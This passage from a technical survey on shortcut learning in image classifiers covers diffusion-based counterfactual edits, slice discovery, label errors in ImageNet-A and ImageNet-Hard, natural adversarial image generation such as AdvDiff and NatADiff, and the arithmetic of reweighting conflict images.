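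Neuhaus and colleagues also intervened inside the network with SpuFix, a method that removes a spurious component's contribution to the class score whenever that contribution is positive. SpuFix raised the adversarially trained network's separation score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy on the ImageNet test images from 57.4% to 56.8%. Changing only these components altered the predictions, which is direct evidence that the network used them. A person still has to judge whether a component represents only the feeder.

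#### Editing the cue with a diffusion model

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduces FastDiME, which makes the edit with a diffusion model. It starts from a partly noised photograph instead of pure noise. A separate classifier, trained to recognise the cue, guides the model towards an image with or without it. Other guidance terms penalise differences from the original, and an automatically generated mask restores the regions that should not change. The result is a counterfactual, here a version of the image in which only the cue differs.

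To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers on three different training sets for each task. The cue appeared in 100% of the positive examples in one set, 75% in another and 50% in the third. At 50%, the cue gave no information about the label. The researchers then flipped the cue in a balanced set of test images and measured the average absolute change in the predicted probability.

| Label | Cue | 100% | 75% | 50% |
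|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

In every task, the change was largest for the classifier trained on the most biased data. The predictions also shifted in the expected direction. For the most biased heart classifier, removing a pacemaker from the image lowered the predicted probability of disease by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26.

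The predictions of the classifiers trained on balanced data still changed. For the pacemaker, the average absolute change was 0.12, but increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, leaving average changes of 0.01 and 0.02. This suggests that the edits disturbed predictions in ways unrelated to a consistent pacemaker shortcut. The absolute change alone would therefore overstate reliance on the pacemaker, so a classifier trained on balanced data is a useful baseline.

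Weng and colleagues argue that this test provides evidence that is unavailable from a simple comparison of accuracy. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have text markings, a classifier may do worse when the usual pattern changes, but the accuracy gap does not show whether it uses the pacemaker or the markings. Editing only the pacemaker can separate the effects of the two features.

The test fails if the edit also changes the object. A diffusion model can learn the same correlations as the classifier, so removing a pacemaker might also make the heart look healthier. The prediction would then probably change even if the classifier ignores pacemakers. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the cue classifier for the medical images only on patients with the disease, and used the mask to limit the area of the edit. Some edits still altered more than the intended cue, including several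 that were supposed to remove only a smile.

An edit can also change too little. The cue classifier may change its prediction after an alteration that people can hardly see, and then it stops guiding the edit. The smile or pacemaker is still in the image, so if the classifier under test keeps its prediction, people could wrongly conclude that it does not use that cue. People therefore need to check that the cue has changed and that the object has not.

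### Grouping errors into slices

All of these tests require a suspected feature. Slice discovery looks for one by grouping images on which a classifier does badly. For photographs, the method in *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) first computes each image's CLIP features. It then fits clusters whose members have similar contents, true labels and predictions. Finally, it subtracts the main class's average features from the cluster's and finds the phrase closest to the difference. For a cluster of sharks that the classifier missed, that phrase might be "sand".

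To evaluate Domino, the researchers built 1,235 test cases with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Low accuracy on a slice does not show what caused the errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues studied three kinds of slice: those that are rare in training, those where a correlation with the label breaks down, and those with many wrong labels. All three can have low accuracy, but only the second necessarily involves a spurious cue. On slices of that second kind, sorting images by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's clustering. One likely reason is that when a model relies heavily on a shortcut, its false alarms contain the cue and its missed objects lack it, so sorting by type of error also separates images by cue.

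Even a convincing description can be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought a network failed to detect an object. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. Of the descriptions they could test, 73% were correct for slices from Domino, 49% for slices from another method called PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors.

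Descriptions that fitted more images in the slice were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. These algorithms look for errors, so they may pick out the few failures from a group on which the network usually does well. The three people who saw each slice all gave the same description only 25% of the time.

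In one case all three agreed on "broccoli on pizza". If accuracy is low on new photographs of broccoli on pizza, the pizza may be a misleading cue, or the broccoli may be small and partly covered. Removing the pizza from the images while leaving the broccoli unchanged could distinguish these explanations. This matters for methods such as SafeFix, which use a diagnosis to guide how they make new training images.

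### Wrong labels and images with two classes

Some apparent model errors are mistakes in the dataset. Volunteers cropping ImageNet-A for Li and colleagues removed 127 of its 7,500 photographs, either because the photograph showed more than one class or because the labelled object was unrecognisable even to someone who knew the label. One photograph labelled "lynx" also contained chairs, another showed both a pug and a Rottweiler, and a third was labelled "ambulance" but did not show one. The removed photographs were under 2% of the dataset, but graduate students had already checked it by hand.

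Searching for the hardest images brings in many more labelling mistakes. Taesiri and colleagues collected 13,925 images from existing datasets that one CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed versions. They removed 295 obviously unusable images, such as a black image labelled "great white shark", and flagged another 3,133 as ambiguous. Three students reviewed every flagged image, and 38 others reviewed 50 each. The researchers kept a flagged image only if all three students accepted its label, or if two did and so did every additional reviewer, of whom there had to be at least one. This removed 2,280 images. They dropped another 370 from classes that overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

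Together, the checks removed 21% of the original collection. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are wrong or doubtful. Reviewers who are asked only whether the given label is acceptable can also miss a second object in the image. For images from the main ImageNet set, Taesiri and colleagues therefore combined two sets of labels and counted any listed class as correct.

Generated images need the same check. Collins and colleagues found that when they steered a diffusion model too strongly towards a wrong class, some pictures showed an object of that class alongside the intended object, and others showed it in place of the intended object. A classifier that predicts that class for such a picture has not necessarily made a mistake.

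## How are natural-looking errors generated?

Researchers use generative models in two ways to produce images that a classifier gets wrong. They can generate many ordinary images and keep the misclassified ones, or they can steer the model towards an image that the classifier will misclassify. Steering wastes fewer images, but it can fool the classifier through changes that people cannot see.

### Generating many images and keeping the errors

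Filtering requires only an image generator and a classifier. A researcher generates many images of a shovel, for example, runs the classifier on each one and keeps those it labels as something else. *ImageNet-D* (2024) uses this approach to build a test set of diffusion-generated images on which vision models fail. The classifier does not influence the generator, so this approach does not add perturbations designed to fool the classifier.

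However, many of the images that pass the filter are not real classifier errors, because they do not show the intended object. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion with prompts based on ImageNet class names, and a ResNet-50 recognised the intended class in only 40% of the images. Some class names are ambiguous. For example, "drake" can mean a male duck or a musician. *VENOM* discarded every name for which the ResNet-50 misclassified the generated image, which left 466 of the 1,000 classes and raised accuracy to 72%. This check may also have removed classes that Stable Diffusion draws correctly but the ResNet-50 gets wrong. People still need to look at the 28% that were still misclassified to find the real classifier errors.

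### Searching a GAN's latent space

Early steering methods used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image, and the other network tries to tell generated images from real ones. Similar latent vectors usually produce similar images, so a researcher can search for an error by changing the vector instead of the pixels.

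Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, start from a real image x. They train an additional network, the inverter I, to find a latent vector from which the generator G can approximately reproduce x. They then try random vectors near this one, widening the range until the classifier f changes its prediction. The aim is to find

z* = the vector z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x),

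and G(z*) is the new image. The search needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients.

Fading the vertical stroke of a handwritten 5 was enough to make a small network classify it as a 3. In small photographs of churches and towers, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. These changes give clues about what the classifier responds to. But the search requires only that the prediction change, not that the picture still show a church, so "tower" may be a reasonable label if a tree has become a tower.

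Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, added a safeguard against this. Their generator receives a class label y as well as a latent vector z, and it comes with a classifier of its own, c. To make an image of class y that the classifier f labels as the wrong class ỹ, they look for the vector z that minimises

−log f(ỹ | G(z, y)) + λ₁ D(z, z⁰) − λ₂ log c(y | G(z, y)).

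The term with f is small when the classifier under attack gives the wrong class a high probability, and the term with c is small when the GAN's own classifier still classifies the image as the intended class. D keeps the images varied by penalising moves of z far from a random starting vector z⁰, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms.

Song and colleagues also had crowd workers check their images. They generated 1,000 images of each handwritten digit, all of them misclassified by a classifier with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. Five workers labelled each image. The majority label matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made against one such classifier and 88.8% of those made against another. For the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of the images intended as 1s did not count as generated errors.

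*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) describes a method that fine-tunes a GAN's generator to produce errors directly, instead of searching for a suitable vector each time. The method achieved a success rate of 80%, and it can use large GANs trained on ImageNet.

Searching works less well for detailed photographs. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) point out in *AdvDiff* that a generator learns to turn random vectors into images, not vectors pushed along a classifier's gradient. GAN latent vectors also have few dimensions, so a small push can change a lot in the picture. The image may be distorted, or it may actually show the class that the attacker wanted the classifier to predict by mistake. When they applied this kind of attack to BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, the share of generated images that fell within the range of real ones (precision) dropped from 0.95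 to 0.81.

### Steering a diffusion model with AdvDiff

A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, so a classifier can nudge it a little each time instead of making one large change at the start. Dai and colleagues used this property in AdvDiff. At each step, the diffusion model follows a direction called the score, which shows how to change the unfinished image to make it more probable. AdvDiff adds a term for the wrong class:

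score = −(1/β(t)) [ω ε(xₜ, t, y) + (1 − ω) ε(xₜ, t)] + s ∇ log p(ỹ | xₜ).

- xₜ is the unfinished image at time t, which counts down from pure noise to zero.
- y is the intended class and ỹ is the wrong class that the classifier should predict.
- ε(xₜ, t, y) is the noise that the diffusion model predicts when it is given the intended class, and ε(xₜ, t) is its prediction without any class.
- β(t) is the amount of noise in the image at time t.
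- ω sets how strongly the model follows the intended class. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two noise predictions.
- p(ỹ | xₜ) is the probability that the surrogate classifier gives the wrong class, ∇ is the gradient with respect to xₜ, and s is the strength of this push.

The part in square brackets is ordinary guidance towards a class such as "tiger". The last term pushes the image towards whatever makes the surrogate predict the wrong class. Dai and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the two labels are independent given the noisy image.

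After generating an image, AdvDiff also changes the starting noise in the direction that would have made the wrong class more probable, then generates the image again. The ImageNet experiments used up to five such rounds.

Image quality fell less than with a GAN, with precision dropping from 0.94 to 0.90. The images fooled the ResNet-50 that had steered them 99.8% of the time, but most did not fool other networks. Only 20.5% fooled the similar but deeper ResNet-152, 14.9% fooled Inception-v3 (an older convolutional network) and 17.8% fooled a vision transformer. Steering the images away from the intended class, without choosing a particular wrong one, raised these rates to 52.0%, 42.7% and 36.0% but produced lower-quality images.

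### Why plain gradients tend to produce hidden perturbations

Poor transfer suggests that many of these images exploit weaknesses of one particular network instead of a visible cue that other networks also use. This is partly due to the kind of classifier that provides the gradient. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), which popularised classifier guidance, used classifiers trained for the purpose on images with the same kinds of noise that occur during sampling. But someone who wants to fool an ordinary classifier has to use that classifier's own gradients, and it has usually been trained only on clean images.

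*GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary classifier with one trained on noisy images, using drawings of four kinds of sports ball. The ordinary classifier was right on 99.2% of clean drawings but only 26.65% of noisy ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions from one sampling step to the next. When each classifier steered the diffusion model, the ordinary one recognised the requested ball in 15.63% of the finished images, and the one trained on noisy images did so in 96.88%.

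Vaeth and colleagues raised the figure from 15.63% to 39.06% by giving the classifier an estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy image. When they also smoothed the gradient across steps, it reached 85.94%. These percentages come from the same classifiers that steered the images, and each is based on only 64 images. However, a separate measure of image quality also improved greatly.

A cleaner image may still not show the target class. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, used an ordinary ResNet-50 to steer a diffusion model towards an indigo bird. The classifier's loss fell to a low level even when the picture did not show the bird. They then removed the diffusion model and compared the ResNet-50 with a classifier trained on noise, following each one's gradient for 1,000 steps from a random background.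 Only the classifier trained on noise produced something that resembled the target class, a cockerel or a goldfinch.

Shen and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. If a loss never exceeds C, the slope of its average over random noise of standard deviation σ is at most C√(2/π)/σ. Unlike an ordinary classifier, one trained to handle noise therefore cannot change its output sharply in response to a tiny change in the image. The image has to change visibly before the prediction changes.

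Suppose a diffusion model is generating an image of a tiger while a ResNet-50 steers it towards "toilet paper". The diffusion model pulls the image towards a realistic tiger, and the quickest way to also make the ResNet-50 classify it as toilet paper may be to add a faint pixel pattern that people cannot see. Collins and colleagues, whose NatADiff method tries to avoid this, suggest that such patterns are common because images with small adversarial perturbations often lie very close to natural ones.

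A test with altered images supports their explanation. They generated images with an AdvDiff-style method, using Stable Diffusion and a ResNet-50 surrogate. At first, 99.6% of the images fooled the ResNet-50. When they averaged its predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale versions of each image, only 35.2% did. Such alterations often destroy a pixel pattern but usually leave a visible object or background recognisable. However, their settings may have favoured small changes to the image, because the classifier guided only the last fifth of the generation process, when the picture's main contents are largely fixed.

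Other methods change where or when the steering happens. VENOM averages the gradient over successive steps, switches it off as soon as the classifier predicts the wrong class, and switches it back on if later steps undo the error. This limits distortion but does not favour visible cues over hidden ones.

Haque, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*, alter the numbers that represent the class name in Stable Diffusion's text prompt. They found that when an earlier method of this kind, SD-NAE, ran for more steps, its images gradually lost the intended class. Their own method fooled the classifier 79% of the time, but its last stage adds a small perturbation directly to the pixels, so this rate does not show how many errors come from visible content.

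### NatADiff, step by step

Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to generate images with visible elements of the class that the classifier wrongly predicts, because natural errors often contain such elements. They use Stable Diffusion 1.5, which works on a compressed form of the image and then decodes it into pixels. The formulas below leave out the decoding. To make an image of a tiger that a ResNet-50 labels "toilet paper", the method works as follows.

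#### Estimating the finished tiger

The surrogate classifier receives an estimate of the finished image, not the noisy one. A noisy image is the original image multiplied by α(t), plus noise multiplied by β(t). Subtracting the predicted noise and undoing the multiplication gives the estimate:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − β(t) ε(xₜ, t, y)) / α(t).

Collins and colleagues leave the classifier out of the earliest steps. It begins to steer at timestep 700, counting down from 1,000.

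#### Averaging over altered versions

NatADiff makes several altered versions of the estimated tiger, using image transforms such as crops and rotations. It averages the ResNet-50's raw class scores over these versions, converts the result into a probability for "toilet paper" and calculates the gradient. A pixel pattern that raises the score only in one exact position tends to cancel out in the average, while a visible strip of white paper would raise the score in most versions. The method then scales the gradient to a fixed length, so s alone controls how strong the push is.

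#### Naming both classes in the prompt

The new part of the method, which Collins and colleagues call adversarial boundary guidance, uses the diffusion model's own knowledge of the two classes. At each step, the model predicts the noise three times: with no prompt, with the prompt "tiger" and with the prompt "toilet paper and tiger". The score becomes

score = −(1/β(t)) [ε(xₜ, t) + (ω − μω) v_y + μρ v_{y∩ỹ}] + s ∇ log p(ỹ | xₜ).

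Most of the symbols have the same meaning as in AdvDiff's formula. The new ones are:

- v_y = ε(xₜ, t, y) − ε(xₜ, t), the change in the noise prediction when the prompt names the tiger.
- v_{y∩ỹ} = ε(xₜ, t, y∩ỹ) − ε(xₜ, t), the change when the prompt names both the tiger and the toilet paper.
- μ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight moves from the tiger prompt to the combined prompt.
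- ρ, the strength of the guidance from the combined prompt.

The NatADiff experiments set ω and ρ to 7.5 and μ to 0.2, so the tiger prompt has a weight of 6 and the combined prompt has a weight of 1.5. If μ is 0, the combined prompt disappears and the formula is the same as AdvDiff's except for the gradient term, where NatADiff uses the estimated image and the average over altered versions.

#### Going back and trying again

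Strong steering can make an unfinished image unrealistic. NatADiff uses time-travel sampling so that the diffusion model can repair it. After a denoising step, the method adds noise back to the image and repeats the step. Between timesteps 800 and 500, it carries out each step five times.

If the ResNet-50 still does not predict "toilet paper" for the finished image, NatADiff increases s and generates another image. It makes up to five attempts, so its success rate against the surrogate includes successes on later attempts.

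Collins and colleagues use this example to show what each part does. Averaging over altered versions adds visible features of the target class, and the combined prompt adds more. Time-travel sampling mainly improves image quality.

#### Choosing the wrong class

The toilet-paper example uses a target with no obvious connection to tigers. In the version that the researchers call "targeted", the program chooses the wrong class at random. In the "untargeted" version, it chooses the class whose name is most similar to the intended one, so it still aims at a particular class. It measures similarity with CLIP's text encoder, which turns each class name into a list of numbers, and picks the name whose list points in the closest direction:

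ỹ = the class k, other than y, with the largest value of C(y) · C(k) / (‖C(y)‖ ‖C(k)‖),

where C is the text encoder. The choice often makes the error easier to produce, but also less serious. Mistaking one dog breed for another says little about backgrounds or other shortcuts.

### How often the images fool classifiers

Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images in each main experiment and tested them on nine ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the results when a ResNet-50 steered the generation. Success means a classifier gives an image any label other than the intended class. PGD adds a small perturbation to an existing photograph, and ACA alters the photograph's visible content. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model to change a photograph while keeping it close to the original. FID-A is the Fréchet Inception Distance to ImageNet-A, so a lower number means a closer match.

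| Images | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Average of the other eight | Average of all nine | FID-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 94.7 |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | 17.6% | not measured |
| AdvDiff-style, targeted | 99.6% | 31.4% | 39.0% | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff-style, untargeted | 99.9% | 38.9% | 45.7% | 92.7 |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 47.2% | 76.8 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% | 52.9% | 77.9 |
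| NatADiff, targeted | 96.9% | 51.8% | 56.8% | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3% | 64.3% | 68.2% | 95.9 |

The published averages include the surrogate, which makes transfer look better than it is. This matters most for PGD. Its average is 17.6%, but the other eight classifiers mislabelled only 7.3% of its images, hardly more than their error rate on clean photographs. Untargeted NatADiff still leads without the surrogate, at 64.3%, but targeted NatADiff is only about 2 points ahead of ACA.

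Adversarial training provided little protection. The adversarially trained ResNet and Inception networks mislabelled 65.3% and 66.8% of the untargeted images, about as many as most of the ordinary networks did. ViT-H, a large vision transformer, mislabelled the fewest, at 45.3%. Averaging predictions over altered versions of each image also helped little, reducing the ResNet-50's error rate on untargeted NatADiff images only from 99.3% to 96.6%. This is good evidence that most of these errors do not depend on a fragile pixel pattern.

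The clean photographs are a poor baseline for images generated from scratch, because classifiers also mislabel many Stable Diffusion images that were not steered towards a wrong class. Even after Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues removed the ambiguous class names, a ResNet-50 mislabelled 28% of these unsteered images. In a NatADiff experiment with weak classifier guidance, the ResNet-50 used for steering mislabelled only 38% of 50 images, yet each of the other eight classifiers mislabelled between 26% and 38%. Part of the apparent transfer therefore probably comes from ambiguous prompts or from how Stable Diffusion draws certain classes. A matched control would run the same classifiers on images generated from the same prompts without steering.

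The researchers also removed parts of targeted NatADiff one at a time. Success against the other eight classifiers fell from 51.8% to 42.4% without the averaging over altered versions, and to 46.7% without the combined prompt. Both figures are well above the 31.4% for the AdvDiff-style method, so other differences, such as the earlier start of classifier steering, probably contributed too.

Steering with other networks gave similar results, with one exception. When ViT-H steered the images towards random classes, average success rose to 73.2%, but the pictures contained obvious defects. Collins and colleagues conclude that these defects inflated the success rate. A classifier may mislabel a badly distorted tiger without relying on a shortcut.

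### Do people still see the intended class?

Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 images each, drawn at random from those steered by a ResNet-50. Participants chose whether each image contained the intended class, the target class or neither. They chose the intended class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%.

Most of the images in the study therefore kept their intended label, but the study used only 148 easily recognisable classes. This excluded the fine distinctions and many of the unclear names that affect the main results. The task was also easier than labelling an image from scratch, because participants already knew which two classes to look for. They could not answer "both", so a picture of a tiger next to a toilet roll could count as a correct image of a tiger.

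Stronger guidance makes such pictures more common. Increasing μ from 0 to 0.5 raised success against the other eight classifiers from 46.7% to 65.9%. But at high values, the target object began to appear beside the intended one or replace it, so some of the higher success rate may come from correct predictions. Images in which the target replaced the intended object would also have wrong labels in training. The value at which the target began to appear varied between pairs of classes. The researchers chose 0.2 after inspecting images by hand.

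### Do the images resemble real errors?

Collins and colleagues argue that NatADiff images resemble natural errors more closely than those from plain classifier guidance. FID-A, which measures distance from ImageNet-A, supports this only for the targeted version. That version scores 77.3, compared with 92.4 for the AdvDiff-style method. The untargeted version transfers best but scores 95.9, slightly further from ImageNet-A than the clean photographs at 94.7. Fooling many classifiers is therefore not enough to show that an image resembles a real error.

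The researchers attribute the difference to the choice of target. They say natural errors often combine features of unrelated classes, as the targeted version does, whereas similar classes are easier to blend into a clean picture. This is plausible, but the combined prompt had little effect on the distance, as targeted NatADiff still scored 78.9 without it.

DiffAttack and ACA produce images closer to ImageNet-A than NatADiff does, scoring 76.8 and 77.9 (lower is closer), although both start from existing photographs. Collins and colleagues attribute these low scores to the source photographs, but the unaltered photographs score 94.7, so the alterations must have moved them closer to ImageNet-A.

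FID-A is also a limited test of resemblance. It depends on the images' classes, objects and style, and does not show whether the same cue causes the errors. It also varies with the number of images, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. In a smaller test with 150 images per setting, NatADiff's scores were above 200.

The researchers also plotted the ResNet-50's internal features for 12 pairs of classes. The generated images formed clusters between the real images of the intended class and those of the target class. This is expected, because the method used the same ResNet-50 to steer the images. It confirms that the method worked as designed, but not that real errors lie in the same place.

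NatADiff differs from many real shortcuts in a more basic way, because its combined prompt names the target object itself rather than something that usually appears near it. Toilet paper beside a tiger is a core feature of the class "toilet paper", whereas a feeder is only a spurious cue for "hummingbird". Some NatADiff images may therefore test how a classifier chooses between two visible objects rather than whether it relies on a misleading background. The students who selected ImageNet-A's photographs, by contrast, tried to avoid pictures that showed two of its classes.

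### The cost of a large set

NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per image on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, so generating 100,000 images would take about 119 days on one card. The AdvDiff-style method takes 13.5 seconds per image, or about 16 days for 100,000, and PGD takes 0.3 seconds per image. Checking the labels by hand would take additional time.

Collins and colleagues do not report retraining a classifier on NatADiff images. They leave using the method to detect or defend against natural errors to future work.

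## Why should training on errors weaken a shortcut, and when should it not?

Training on errors should weaken a shortcut because it reduces how often the spurious cue agrees with the label. In the bird example, a classifier that uses only the background gets the 950 matching images right and the 50 conflict images wrong. Multiplying the loss on those 50 by a factor w, or showing each one w times per pass, gives each of them w times as much weight in training.

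### Weighting the conflict images

With this weighting, the background agrees with the label in a fraction of the training set equal to

950 / (950 + 50w).

The bird's shape predicts the label correctly on 90% of images regardless of the background, so its reliability stays at 90% for every w. The table shows how the best classifier combining the two features would behave.

| w | Background's reliability | Odds for the class the background suggests | Accuracy on matching images | Accuracy on conflict images |
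|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19 to 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 79% | 3.8 to 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 19 | 50% | even | 90% | 90% |
| 38 | 33% | 1 to 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 9% | 1 to 10.5 | 0% | 100% |

At a w of about 2.1, the background's reliability falls to 90%, the same as the shape's. Above that, the best classifier follows the shape whenever the two features disagree. Its accuracy on conflict images rises from 0% to 90%, but its accuracy on the original mix of images falls from 95% to 90% because the background was useful there.

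The jump is so sudden only because the example treats every shape as equally clear. If a bird is blurred and its shape favours the right class by only 3 to 1, a misleading background still outweighs the shape at w = 5. The background carries no information at w = 19, so the shape decides even this case.

Above w = 19, the background predicts the opposite class, so water becomes evidence for a landbird. At w = 38, this evidence outweighs an unclear shape, and the classifier starts to mislabel ordinary waterbirds over water. Above w = 171, it outweighs every shape. Training on the 50 errors alone is the extreme case, because the background then never matches the bird's class. Collected errors therefore need to be mixed with ordinary images.

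### What the arithmetic assumes

Training on errors weakens a shortcut only if the errors are conflict images. Suppose the first classifier uses shape instead of the background and gets 100 images wrong, 95 of which have a matching background. Giving these errors more weight leaves the background's reliability at 95% but lowers the shape's reliability to 82% at w = 2 and to 50% at w = 9. Training on the errors would then push the classifier towards the background. This is a practical concern because many ImageNet-A errors seem to come from small objects and clutter.

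The labels also have to be right. Suppose 10 of the 950 matching images are mislabelled, such as a waterbird over water labelled "landbird". A background classifier disagrees with those labels, so these images make up 10 of the 60 collected errors, or about 17%. Taesiri and colleagues estimated a similar rate of mislabelling, 14.7%, for ImageNet-Hard even after cleaning.

Without weighting, the 10 images make up 1% of the training set. At w = 19 they carry 9% of the total weight, and the shape agrees with the given label only 83% of the time. The best classifier still follows the shape when shape and background disagree, but it becomes less sure about the easiest images. For a bird with a waterbird's shape over water, the probability of "waterbird" falls from 90% to 76%. The classifier would call that bird a landbird if w rose above about 60, compared with 171 if the labels were correct.

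Finally, the network must be able to learn a core feature. If the birds are so small that their shape identifies the class correctly only 60% of the time, weighting the errors by 19 still makes the background useless, but accuracy on the original mix falls from 95% to 60%. Park and colleagues found that when the texture of their digits gave no information about the class, accuracy on conflict images depended strongly on how easily a simple classifier could read the digit's shape from the network's features.

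### Why weighting can fail in a large network

A large network can also memorise individual images, and *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains why this can favour the cue. In the bird example, a network that relies on the background has to memorise 50 exceptions, while one that relies on shape has to memorise 100. Weighting does not change these numbers. Once the network has memorised a conflict image, its loss on that image is close to zero, so multiplying the loss by 19 makes little difference.

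Discarding 900 of the matching images leaves 50 matching and 50 conflict images. A rule based on the background still has 50 exceptions, but one based on the shape now has only about 10. The experiments fit this explanation. Larger networks had a higher worst-group error when trained with weighting, but a lower one when trained on a smaller, balanced set. On the CelebA portraits, a large network trained on the balanced set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a smaller model trained with weights. Their average errors were almost the same, at about 11%.

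For models too small to memorise their training data, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) recommends weighting instead, because it makes better use of the available images.

Retraining only the last layer leaves less room for memorising, but the right weight then depends on the amount of data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a rare class that makes up a fraction π of n images. The last layer receives d features, and δ = d/n. The weight that makes the two classes equally accurate is

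R + (R − 1) δ / (2π − δ),

where R is the ratio of common to rare images. If the same formula holds for the 50 conflict images, R is 19 and π is 0.05. The weight is then 23.5 with 20 features and 37 with 50 features. With 100 features or more, no weight makes the two groups equally accurate. The derivation assumes Gaussian data and a squared loss, but in tests on CelebA, Stromberg and colleagues also found that smaller samples needed larger weights.

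### Simple features and weak gradients

A network may keep using a cue even when another feature is just as reliable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined two pictures into one image, either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Each half predicted the label perfectly, but every network relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change the predictions. Larger networks, adversarial training and ensembles gave the same result. At w = 2.1, where background and shape are equally reliable, a network would therefore probably still use the background if it is easier to read than the shape.

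Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express this preference as a formula. They model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Each rule costs L bits to describe, plus an average of D extra bits per image to correct its predictions. A complex core feature then beats a simple cue only when the number of images exceeds

(L_core − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_core).

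Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the background rule. If the background rule is right on 79% of images, the shape rule is favored only with more than about 3,700 images. If the background rule is right on 50%, about 1,900 are enough. The number of images in the formula means independent images, so showing 50 photographs 19 times each is not the same as having 950 different ones. This is a reason to collect or generate new conflict images.

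Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with small watermarks, and the networks changed features in the predicted order. The theory also predicts that too much data can do harm, because with enough images a network may switch from the core feature to a spurious cue that is more complex but predicts the training labels better.

A preference for simple features can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with the newer optimiser Muon on digits with an added pixel that predicts the class. Stochastic gradient descent, which has the stronger preference for simple features, did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but worse when the pixel was bright.

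A cue can also persist because of gradient starvation, the loss of training signal once the cue fits most images. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this in a small network. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), in which researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. A network trained on these images learned the brightness difference at the expense of other features.

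With cross-entropy, each image pushes on the network's output with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In the bird example, p starts at about 0.5, so the 1,000 images push with a total strength of about 500. Once the network gives 95% probability to the class that usually appears with the background, each of the 950 matching images pushes with a strength of 0.05 and each of the 50 conflict images with 0.95. The total falls to 95, even though the network may have learned nothing about shape. The conflict images contribute half of that total, 47.5, and weighting them by 19 raises their contribution to about 900.

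This works only until the network memorises the conflict images, so weighting has to begin before then or use errors on new images.

### When the network encounters the cue

Park and colleagues tested whether a cue's reliability early in training affects a network's later behavior. They trained small networks on textured digits, varying how often the texture matched the digit, then fine-tuned them all on images whose texture strongly predicted the class. After one pass of fine-tuning, a convolutional network scored 63.3% on conflict images if the texture had initially matched 25% of the time, 12.5% if it had matched 75% of the time, and 3.2% if it had always matched. A small attention-based network was less sensitive, scoring 95.4% if the texture had initially matched 25% of the time and 48.0% if it had always matched.

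The cue has to become less informative for the shortcut to weaken. Making the early images less clear did not have the same benefit. In tests with fixed image features, classifiers fitted to degraded digits whose texture still always matched their class scored only 3.8% on conflict images.

In the researchers' tests on small photographs, one pass of fine-tuning undid most of the benefit. After 48 passes, every network scored 0% on conflict images, whatever it had seen first. Error training usually reverses the order, with the network learning the cue first and seeing the extra conflict images later. These experiments do not test that order, but they suggest that recent training images have a strong influence, so a network fine-tuned on errors could relearn the shortcut if it later trains on ordinary biased images.

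### Training images as players in a game

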